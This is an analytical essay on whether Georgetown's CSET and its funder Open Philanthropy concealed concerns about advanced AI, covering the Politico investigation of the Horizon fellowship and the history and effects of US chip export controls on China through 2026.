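It is unclear how many of CSET's early analysts shared this view. The essay came out six years after the centre opened, and "not AGI-pilled" covers both people who reject the idea of AGI and people who have never thought much about it. Narayanan and Kapoor also show that sceptics need not avoid the subject, since they discuss superintelligence openly in order to reject it. The JASON scientists had done the same for the Pentagon in 2017.

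In a September 2025 guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call their position a worldview and contrast it with a "superintelligence worldview". They note that each can seem almost tautological to those who hold it. This may help explain why readers see CSET's omissions so differently. Someone who assumes AI is a normal technology won't notice that a paper on AI accidents leaves out loss of control, but someone from the AI safety community will notice immediately.

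But the normal-technology view does not explain why CSET chose the near-term subjects it did. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, pointed out that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. An analyst who considered AI normal could have studied any of these harms in 2019. CSET wrote mostly about national security because its founders set it up to advise national security officials.

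Opposite beliefs about AI can also lead to similar recommendations. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but mainly because AI is not normal. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. So it's risky to infer what analysts believe about AGI from the policies they recommend.

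### The Politico investigation

The best-known case for a concealed agenda is Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It is mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. Horizon places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries, which a 1970 law allows. Its executive director and co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked at CSET. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology.

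Bordelon documented a large network of people and money. The conclusions he and his sources drew about what the network was doing are harder to establish.

| Subject | What Bordelon documented | What he or his sources inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Four senators prominent in AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. One fellow had come straight from OpenAI. | The fellows may write laws that suit their funder. |
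| Federal agencies | Current or former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. | The funder is steering officials towards long-term risks. |
| Think tanks | Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and had funded CSET and CNAS. | Experts with the same funder push Congress in the same direction. |
| AI companies | Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. | Licences for advanced AI would protect these companies from competitors. |

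The most awkward document for Open Philanthropy was an August 2022 description of the fellowship, in which its staff wrote that they would consider candidates who shared their interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". They also wrote that they valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. The passage about shared interests was missing from Horizon's page by 2023, when Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Horizon may have changed the policy when it took over the programme, but the critics' suspicion is understandable.

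Bordelon also obtained an email from April 2023 in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said he did so because the plan was not final. Alstott kept the plan from the public but told officials plainly what he wanted, whereas CSET's early staff had published freely but said little about AGI to anyone.

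The evidence that the fellows changed policy was weaker. Bordelon cited an Open Philanthropy web page where staff had written that fellows would help with "drafting legislation", and photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum. But a Senate committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about chips and science, and a senator's office said its biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". The offices had reasons to play down outside help, but Bordelon did not identify a provision that a fellow had written for Open Philanthropy's benefit.

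His sources had different complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called the network's fixation on speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing", and feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also thought that licensing would entrench the leading companies, because few others could meet the requirements. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to the arrangement itself, because he thought that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest.

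Others made the charge of concealment. "It's all kind of hidden," said Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a supposedly separate foundation.

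Within four days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". This claim went further than the evidence, since Bordelon had found the names and placements of many fellows on Horizon's own website.

### The replies

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that the organisation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said that it funded many people working on AI policy who did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe, and called the idea that money motivated it or its grantees "misguided". He thought rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and help smaller competitors, but Raji and Venkatasubramanian thought they would do the opposite. Moskovitz promised to give any profits from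 Anthropic to charity.

Zwetsloot said that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that fellows disagreed about existential risk. CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, said that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised the harms of existing AI.

These replies answer the charge of control better than the charge of secrecy. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant of nearly $3 million, because the number was "in flux". Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from its first funder. Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* partly answered Bordelon's question by reporting that Good Ventures, the foundation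 of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

### Critics from the left and right in 2025

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, made a more philosophical version of the argument in 2025. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, accused effective altruists and longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, of creating an "illusion of neutrality". A programme to prevent human extinction seems politically neutral because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but the calculations behind it can make preventing extinction outweigh almost any other concern. For example, a 1% chance of saving a trillion future people counts as saving 10 billion, more people than are alive today. Müller and Spielkamp think that human dignity and justice lose out because they are harder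 to quantify.

This criticism fits organisations that talk about extinction. CSET's early analysts hardly did, but a weaker version applies to them. A count of AI researchers by country looks neutral, but somebody chose to fund it over a study of biased hiring software.

In 2022, the fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Müller and Spielkamp saw this as proof of "direct institutional influence channels". Katz did have access to an important senator, but they gave no example of anything Heinrich did because of him.

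Conservative critics soon found the same network. The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It noted that two of Horizon's leaders had worked at CSET, that Matheny had once sat on its advisory board, and that some fellows had worked on export controls, which many effective altruists support. It also asked Senator Jim Banks's office whether a fellow had helped him with a bill on chip sales, but the office did not answer.

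Horizon replied that it took no policy positions and that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows had a wide range of views. Some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI, which would be unlikely if they had been recruited to campaign about extinction.

By the end of 2025 the dispute had spread to journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticized effective altruist funding of reporters and news outlets. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI had complained to NBC News about a critical story by a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. One of Tarbell's funders appeared in the story, and NBC quietly added a disclosure. Open Philanthropy, another Tarbell funder,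 had been "bothered" by Politico's coverage and hired experienced political communications staff around the time it changed its name.

ChinaTalk also had a Tarbell fellow and advertised the fellowship at the top of its interview with Toner. This shows how hard it is to discuss this funder in an outlet with no connection to it, though it doesn't make her account of CSET less credible.

### What a reader could find out in 2019

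Whether CSET concealed an agenda depends largely on what people could have learned at the time. Someone who looked up the new centre in 2019 could have found a lot of information.

- **The funder's own account.** The short notice that Muehlhauser posted on launch day linked to the full grant page. There Open Philanthropy listed the focus area as "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", above its staff's worries about accidents and arms races.
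- **Newspapers.** On the same day, Anderson (2019), in *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology*, told readers of the Washington Post about the $55 million grant. Anderson named Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz and Tuna, and put Moskovitz's fortune at more than $10 billion. Matheny talked about foreign workers, the theft of information and unspecified "new risks". Nobody in the article mentioned AGI.
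- **The trade press.** Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019) also named Open Philanthropy and the size of its grant.
- **The 80,000 Hours podcast.** In July, Wiblin and Harris mentioned Toner's old job at Open Philanthropy and asked her about machines with general reasoning.

Donors who cared about the distant future had another source, though perhaps not in 2019. According to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the charity Founders Pledge recommended CSET in a report on safeguarding the long-term future, first published in January 2019 and updated in December 2020. Founders Pledge said in its own *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that Open Philanthropy's recommendation had eased some of its concerns about such a new organisation. Toner told these donors that the United States must put "democratic values front and center"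 on AI. She had told the congressional commission on China much the same, so at least in this case she did not keep a different message for sympathetic readers.

CSET's own reports could be much less informative. *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector* (Arnold, Heston and colleagues, September 2019) urged the government to make it easier for foreign AI students, workers and entrepreneurs to come and stay. The front matter describes CSET as a nonpartisan research organisation, thanks 13 people, including Matheny and Carrick Flynn, and states that the authors alone are responsible for their views. It does not name a funder or mention any concern about advanced AI.

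CSET did name its funders elsewhere. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and organisations, reproduces a description of CSET from its first two years. The description is almost identical to the one in the immigration report, but has an extra sentence that credits Open Philanthropy, the Hewlett Foundation and a network of universities.

The immigration report is also unlikely to have been part of a secret campaign against AGI. Arnold and colleagues wanted to bring more AI talent to the United States to "maintain America's AI advantage". Someone who simply wanted to slow AI research would hardly have recommended this, though a funder worried about AGI might support it to keep the United States ahead of China.

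CSET later became more open about its funding. In August 2021 it called Open Philanthropy its "main funder" on its website. The current donor list in CSET's *Funding Policy* shows Open Philanthropy alone in the top band, for gifts of $10 million or more. Google.org and the Musk Foundation are in the next band, and Nvidia and Richard Danzig are among the smallest donors.

The bands make it hard to see how dependent CSET has been on one donor. If the list covers all gifts since 2019, and every other donor gave the maximum for its band, the others gave about $66 million between them. Open Philanthropy's three grants from 2019 to 2021 came to about $102 million, so its share would be at least:

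102 ÷ (102 + 66) ≈ 61%

The true share is probably much higher, since few donors give exactly the maximum. Politico described CSET as "funded almost entirely" by Open Philanthropy.

Anyone who searched could have found the funding and the funder's general motive, so on this evidence neither was concealed. But an official who was handed the immigration report in a meeting would not have learned about them. Knowing that Open Philanthropy was the funder would not have helped much unless the official also knew what it was worried about.

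### Funder, founders and staff

Much of the disagreement about motives comes from treating the funder, the founders and the staff as one group. The funder's motive is the clearest, because Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. But Muehlhauser wrote in his lukeprog posts that the organisation had no single view on whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

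The founders' motives are harder to determine. Matheny told the Washington Post in 2019 that there was "huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply". By 2023 he was running RAND and recommending to Congress that it license advanced AI. His public statements don't show whether he became more worried as the technology improved or had been waiting until officials would listen.

Toner came closest to describing a strategy. She told Wiblin and Harris that people who cared about good outcomes and understood the technology could "slightly tweak how things go" in government. They did not need a grand plan, only "a slightly different set of considerations in mind". Her example was Robert Kennedy, who by one account influenced decisions in the Cuban missile crisis because he thought more about civilians than others in the room. Toner said this on a public podcast, and Kennedy was not hiding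 his concern for civilians from the president, which makes it harder to read her remarks as a plan for quiet influence.

Most of the staff had no comparable connection to the funder's worries, if Toner's 2025 description also holds for the early years. An analyst who doubted AGI could study Chinese chip factories with money from a donor who feared it, and both could be sincere. CSET says its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its staff's ideas. If so, Open Philanthropy influenced the work mainly by choosing which leaders to back.

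So CSET's research could be sincere even though its funder had a larger purpose. If anyone was deliberately keeping quiet about AGI, it was probably the few people who both worried about it and wrote for officials, such as Toner and some of her colleagues from the Oxford programme. Zwetsloot, whom Dafoe had thanked in the Oxford agenda, co-wrote the immigration report. He may have left out AGI deliberately, or he may just have thought it didn't belong in a paper on visas.

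### Too little and too much

Bensinger and others who fear extinction think that people in this network said too little about AGI, a complaint that formed part of the April 2026 dispute over candour. But Raji, Venkatasubramanian and AlgorithmWatch think that people in the network pushed the subject too hard. Both complaints came up in *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon fellowship and EA*, where effective altruists discussed Bordelon's investigation. One commenter cited the campaigner Holly Elmore, who had written that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public advocacy for a pause in AI development because it could jeopardise their influence.

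Both descriptions can be right, because they mostly concern different years and institutions. CSET said little about AGI between 2019 and 2021. By autumn 2023, Alstott was warning senators about existential risk, and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, had testified alongside him about AI's long-term risks. In November 2025, CSET's *The Geopolitics of AGI* advertised Toner's return to the podcast on which she had once said that general reasoning was outside CSET's area of expertise.

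The release of ChatGPT could explain this shift, because many people with no connection to Open Philanthropy also started talking about AGI after it came out. A sceptic could instead see a plan in which people gained influence by talking about chips and visas, then used it to talk about extinction. The dates fit both explanations, but the first is simpler.

The critics can't both be right about what officials should have heard. Officials in 2019 needed to know about a possible catastrophe from AGI if the risk is serious, but CSET helped them by leaving it out if the idea is "speculative science fiction", as Venkatasubramanian put it.

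They come closer to agreeing about disclosure. The immigration report could have partly satisfied both Skaggs and Bensinger with one sentence in its front matter stating that CSET's main funder worried about catastrophes from advanced AI. That would not have satisfied Raji, who thinks the worry itself leads lawmakers to focus on the wrong problems.

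## Chip export controls and the argument over their purpose

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. These export controls are the best-known policy linked to CSET, whose analysts had argued since 2019 for controls on the machines. The analysts wrote about supply chains and national advantage, and American officials have since given several reasons for the controls. This history is therefore a fair test of the claims that near-term framing made the policy easier to adopt and left it easier for later officials to redirect.

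### How the controls work

CSET encouraged officials to think of AI as a "triad" of computing power, algorithms and data. Anyone who has an algorithm or a dataset can copy it for almost nothing. Computing power comes from physical chips, which a government can count, license and stop at a border.

In *How AI Chips Are Made*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 40% of the growth in AI training compute came from using more chips, 27% from using better ones, and 33% from training for longer. Export controls on chips limit the first two. A company that can't buy new chips can still run its old ones for longer, though its competitors may have advanced by the time it finishes.

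Old chips are also expensive to use. In CSET's *AI Chips*, published in April 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann estimated that an AI application could cost tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips. A country without the latest chips can still build AI but gets much less for its money. This matters most for the largest systems.

An export control is pointless if the buyer can buy the product elsewhere. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner gave the example of light bulbs. A country that refuses to sell them to a rival only hurts its own manufacturers, because the rival can get them anywhere. A chokepoint, by contrast, is a product with only one or a few suppliers that nobody could quickly replace.

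Lithography machines meet this definition. They use light to print a chip's circuits onto silicon, and the most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and delivering one to Taiwan takes several jumbo jets.

Chip-design software is another chokepoint. Engineers can't draw billions of transistors by hand, so they use electronic design automation software. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (October 2022) that three companies led the market and that all three had most of their staff in the United States.

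Software is easier to steal than a machine that takes several aircraft to transport, and Allen thought Chinese designers might pirate old versions. The United States responded by putting pressure on the factories. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology, and every advanced chip factory depends on American machines. A factory in Taiwan that made a banned design for a Chinese company would risk losing its suppliers.

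Controls on chipmaking equipment and controls on chips have different effects, and a government may want one without the other. Equipment controls prevent China from making advanced chips, so it has to keep buying them from American companies. Chip controls immediately reduce the compute available to Chinese AI companies, but those companies also start buying from Chinese chipmakers, who can use the money to improve.

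When the US government stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China in September 2022, critics argued that the ban would give Chinese chipmakers new customers. Allen agreed with their reasoning but thought they had seen only half the policy. The controls on chipmaking equipment that followed a month later were meant to stop Chinese chipmakers from taking advantage of the new demand.

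### CSET's reports and their influence

CSET concentrated on chipmaking equipment. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified lithography as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips with features of 45 nanometres or smaller. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines, and some of the related research took place in the United States. Khan argued that if the three countries coordinated their export controls, China would depend on American and allied chips for high-end AI in the near to medium term.

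Carrick Flynn wrote CSET's recommendations on export controls for AI. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* lists them alongside Khan's brief as ideas for using the supply chain. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) put the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips first among policy aims.

People could accept this argument without a view on AGI. But Flynn had helped with Dafoe's Oxford agenda, so CSET's chip researchers also had access to a more ambitious version. Whoever supplies the chips has some influence over who can train the largest systems, and could refuse to sell to a buyer who seemed about to build something dangerous.

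People from CSET also took government jobs in which they could promote these ideas. Matheny left for a White House post on technology and national security in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, a co-author of a February 2020 report listed by CSET about working with allies on AI, took charge of technology on the National Security Council staff that year. Khan later joined the same staff. Toner told ChinaTalk that CSET's staff had sought out policymakers from the beginning, briefed them and worked with their teams on legislation.

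The policy also resembles the advice. The October 2022 rules restricted manufacturing equipment. Japan and the Netherlands, the two partners Khan had named, announced their own equipment controls in May and June 2023, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China*.

This is good evidence of access and agreement, but weaker evidence that CSET caused the policy. In its annual report for 2025, CSET calls its early work on AI chips "seminal" and says that its research on the Chinese military informed congressional oversight of chip exports. The report is written for donors and is not a neutral source, and the second claim concerns events three years after the rules. In 2025 CSET also recruited Alan Estevez, who was in charge of export controls in October 2022, to its new advisory board. That suggests he thought well of CSET, but not that its papers changed his decisions.

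The government had already begun restricting chip sales to China without CSET. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. Toner recalled that Chinese leaders already assumed by then that the United States would cut them off, and that the first Trump administration's action against the telecoms company ZTE confirmed their view. According to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, the United States put Huawei, another telecoms company, on its export blacklist in May 2019, seven months before Khan's brief. By then, American officials were also pressing the Dutch government to block an EUV sale to China. The United States blacklisted SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in December 2020.

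Ernst did fieldwork in China in 2019, and *Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips* (Ernst, 2020) described the American restrictions as unprecedented by March 2020. CSET therefore probably had little to do with the decision to use chips against China. It may have had more influence on how the United States did so, by explaining which machines mattered and which allies the country would need.

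### The October 2022 rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the new controls on 7 October. They covered four parts of the supply chain:

- American companies, and foreign ones using American technology, needed a licence to sell China chips above a certain performance.
- Factories anywhere in the world needed a licence to make such chips for Chinese designers.
- Chinese factories needed a licence for American equipment if they made advanced chips, such as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below.
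- Chinese companies that wanted to build their own manufacturing equipment needed a licence for American components.

For most of these licences, officials would start from a presumption of denial, which made the requirement close to a ban.

The chip threshold shows that officials had data centres and supercomputers in mind. It covered only chips that were very powerful and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Only chips designed to work together in large numbers, as they do in those facilities, need to communicate that fast. China could still buy powerful chips for video game consoles.

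Allen expected the government to keep the threshold fixed while chips elsewhere improved. Suppose the best chips double in performance every two years, a modest rate chosen only for illustration. By 2026, a Chinese company limited to chips at the 2022 threshold would need four times as many as an American competitor to do the same work. But officials soon changed the threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave military and human rights reasons for the controls. The bureau said China was using the restricted chips to build advanced weapons, make faster military decisions and "commit human rights abuses". Estevez talked about keeping technology with military applications away from China's armed forces and security services.

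### The changing purpose

Toner told 80,000 Hours that officials' explanations for the controls had changed twice since then. Officials first talked about military use and human rights. "Astute observers" soon pointed out that the controls were an odd way to address either concern, because drones carry small chips and recognising faces or speech doesn't take an enormous data centre. Officials then said the aim was to stop China building very advanced AI, which Toner thought made the most sense. By 2025 David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, was defining victory over China as a larger share of the chip market, which Toner called "almost rug pulling".

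Each aim implies a different policy on chip sales, and a different way to tell whether the policy is working.

| Aim | Implication for chip sales to China | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Limit military use and repression | Stop sales to the armed forces, the police and their suppliers, including sales of small chips | Chinese weapons and surveillance systems run short of good chips |
| Limit advanced AI | Stop any company from gathering or renting large numbers of the best chips | Chinese developers fall further behind |
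| Win market share | Sell as many chips as possible | Chinese developers depend on American suppliers |

The documents partly support the first stage of Toner's account. The full text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also discusses modelling nuclear explosions and simulating missiles, which do require supercomputers. Of the 28 Chinese organisations that faced tighter limits, four were on the blacklist because American officials believed their supercomputers contributed to nuclear explosive activities. Large chips therefore fit some of the stated military purposes well, even if they have little to do with drones.

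Officials also had a reason, independent of advanced AI, to block civilian sales. After the 2015 ban, according to Allen, a Chinese military university kept getting Intel's best processors through shell companies and used them to build some of the world's leading supercomputers. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to make the best commercial technology available to the armed forces. If officials could not separate military from civilian buyers, they could only keep chips from the military by blocking sales to all Chinese buyers. A 2022 CSET report that the Chinese military relied on American technology for its AI chips supported the same conclusion.

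Officials wrote in the rule that they meant to limit China's ability to "further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities" for harmful uses. A few weeks earlier, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. In remarks quoted in CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, he said the government had previously used a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead. Within days of the announcement, Allen had concluded that the administration believed the hype about AI's "transformative potential". An attentive reader in 2022 could therefore see that the controls were about the future of AI, but officials presented AI as something that makes armies stronger and did not say that a sufficiently advanced system might be dangerous in itself.

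Toner's second stage is clearest in October 2023. Nvidia had made chips for China that fell just below the threshold, and officials extended the controls to cover them. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the bureau objected that the permitted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". By then, officials were judging chips by whether they could train large models.

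The Biden administration went furthest with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in its last days, in January 2025. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) describes the rule as a complex set of restrictions on AI chips for all but 18 of America's closest allies. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable closed models, so the administration was plainly concerned with advanced AI and not just with its military uses.

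The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. It was also inconsistent about the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China. According to an editor's note in the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*, the government told Nvidia that its H20 exports broke the restrictions on supercomputers. A few months later, it allowed sales to resume.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for a much better chip, Nvidia's H200, and its equivalents. Officials would review sales to China case by case if they met certain conditions, where previously they had presumed denial. This fits the third stage of Toner's account, although China had by then discouraged its own companies from buying some Nvidia chips, which Toner suspected was partly a bargaining tactic.

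### The controls in late 2026

The stated purpose of the controls has changed again since Toner gave her account in November 2025. On 19 November 2026, the administration that had loosened the H200 rules introduced a much stricter one, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries.

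From the start, the controls had not covered renting chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* noted that nothing stopped Chinese firms from training models on cloud services inside or outside China. In 2022, Allen had warned of a related gap that allowed Chinese-owned data centres in a country such as India to buy the banned chips. Officials later required licences for those purchases. In May 2026, they had to confirm that the requirement still applied after the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

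The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of compute to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials thought chips were especially likely to be diverted. Finally, it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

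Officials wrote that the aim was to make it harder for Chinese companies to train "advanced SI models". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", but a footnote explains that an executive order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the rule uses it for ordinary AI too. The wording therefore doesn't mean the government had adopted the AI safety community's worry, though a text search for AGI language would flag nearly every page. The dangers officials listed were better weapons, spying, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation. All are things a hostile government might do with AI, and none involves people losing control of it.

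The timing of the remote access rule suggests that events shaped it more than doctrine did. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that the rule followed the sudden resignation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, which had increased fears about Chinese access to its chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the office in charge of export controls apparently did not take the lead.

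Congress has considered going further. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* discusses four bills, including the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act. The Chip Security Act would require companies to check that their chips stay in authorised places. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026.

### Whether naming advanced AI would have mattered

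Toner's interview gives some support to the claim that vagueness made the controls easier to adopt. She said that "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on. Officials could therefore support a policy that hurt China without agreeing on its exact goal or how to tell whether it was working. Some might have objected if its stated purpose had been to prevent superintelligence.

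But the October 2022 rules did not need many people's agreement. A 2018 law already let the executive branch impose export controls. The bureau put some of the restrictions into force on the day it announced them and collected public comments afterwards. A funder or think tank trying to get a bill through Congress would have had much more reason to worry about wording.

Legal authority is also a good rival explanation for the wording itself. Under the 2018 law, the government controls Americans' activities related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. The bureau used this power to stop Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and it justified the restriction by explaining how such chips could help to model nuclear explosions and missiles. Officials who privately cared most about advanced AI would still have had to write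 about weapons. (According to Lawfare, most details of the military case are also classified, so outsiders can't judge how strong it was.)

There were also diplomatic reasons to justify the controls on military grounds. The United States imposed them alone but wanted Japan and the Netherlands to follow. It could not rely on the main international agreement on such exports, the Wassenaar Arrangement, because new controls there need the consent of every member, including Russia. A Dutch minister could probably defend restrictions on military technology more easily than a plan to keep China permanently behind in AI. Officials may also have wanted to avoid provoking China more than necessary. Toner remembers China's initial response as restrained, though nobody knows whether the wording affected it.

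The AI Diffusion Rule is the closest thing to a test of the claim that the policy became easier to redirect. It was much more openly concerned with advanced AI than the 2022 rules, and it lasted only four months before the next administration announced its end. The 2022 rules, which were framed around weapons, are mostly still in force. This is only one case, and the Diffusion Rule had other weaknesses. It was complicated, it annoyed allies who were not among the favoured 18, and the administration that wrote it was about to leave office. But the case shows that stating a purpose clearly does not protect a policy from a president who disagrees with it.

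Industry had its own reasons to want a change. Allen cited an estimate that Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022, so the company stood to lose a great deal. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) makes a serious case that the chip restrictions were speeding up China's progress by giving Chinese companies more customers, although it praises the equipment controls that the United States coordinated with allies. Nvidia's supporters would have made this case whatever the stated purpose of the 2022 rules.

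Near-term framing may still have had a drawback, because Sacks's idea of winning resembles what CSET published in 2019. Khan wanted China to depend on American and allied chips, which requires that China be able to buy them. Someone worried about AGI would value this dependence mainly because the United States could stop selling at a critical moment, while someone who wants American companies to dominate the market would value the sales themselves. A reader of Khan's summary could have supported either policy. CSET could have ruled out the second by stating when the United States should withhold chips and why, but explaining this would have been hard without discussing how dangerous AI might become.

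The slow response to chip renting is a more doubtful example. If officials had said in 2022 that they wanted to stop Chinese companies from training the most advanced models, critics could have immediately pointed out that the companies could do it on rented chips. But officials had started to talk about training by 2023 and still took three more years to act. They also had a legal problem to solve, since export law was written for goods and technology that change hands. The 2026 rule avoids this problem by controlling the shipment of chips to the data centre that rents them out.

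### Effects on Chinese AI

The evidence that the controls have worked is strongest for equipment. KIEP's *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a Korean study, found a 32.5% decline in China's imports of manufacturing equipment. The decline was notable in regions with advanced factories, including those of the Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix. This figure may overstate the controls' effect, because Chinese companies had been stockpiling machines before October 2022 and would have bought fewer afterwards anyway. Dutch exports to China rose, which suggests that Chinese buyers also switched to machines that were still permitted.

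IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* judges these controls highly effective despite some gaps. It expects China's production of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1–2% of its rivals'. CSET's Hanna Dohmen told CNBC in 2025 that China's chip manufacturing still lagged significantly because of American and allied equipment controls. Toner was more critical of how the government had run the controls. Colleagues who followed the subject closely had asked her why officials were granting so many licences. She also thought the argument over chips had distracted people from the equipment controls, which she considered the stronger policy.

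The gap in chip quality is also large. David Feith, who supports the controls, told Congress that Nvidia's best AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. In *AI and the American Dream*, he projected that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027 and said that Huawei's latest chip was still behind one Nvidia released in 2022. These figures compare single chips. A company can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them, but China can't make many.

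CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* is more sceptical. It says the controls did disrupt China's chip industry, raising some prices and forcing companies to cut jobs. But it describes substantial lost revenue for American and allied companies, and an all-out, state-backed Chinese drive for self-sufficiency that has produced "startling achievements". China had wanted self-sufficiency since at least 2015, so the controls can't be the only cause of this drive, though they probably made it more urgent.

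Many restricted chips have reached China despite the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that these chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity in total, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. An army that wanted a few thousand for weapons design would have had no trouble getting them. So if the aim was to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military altogether, the controls have probably failed, but they may still have limited how many chips Chinese AI companies can gather for training.

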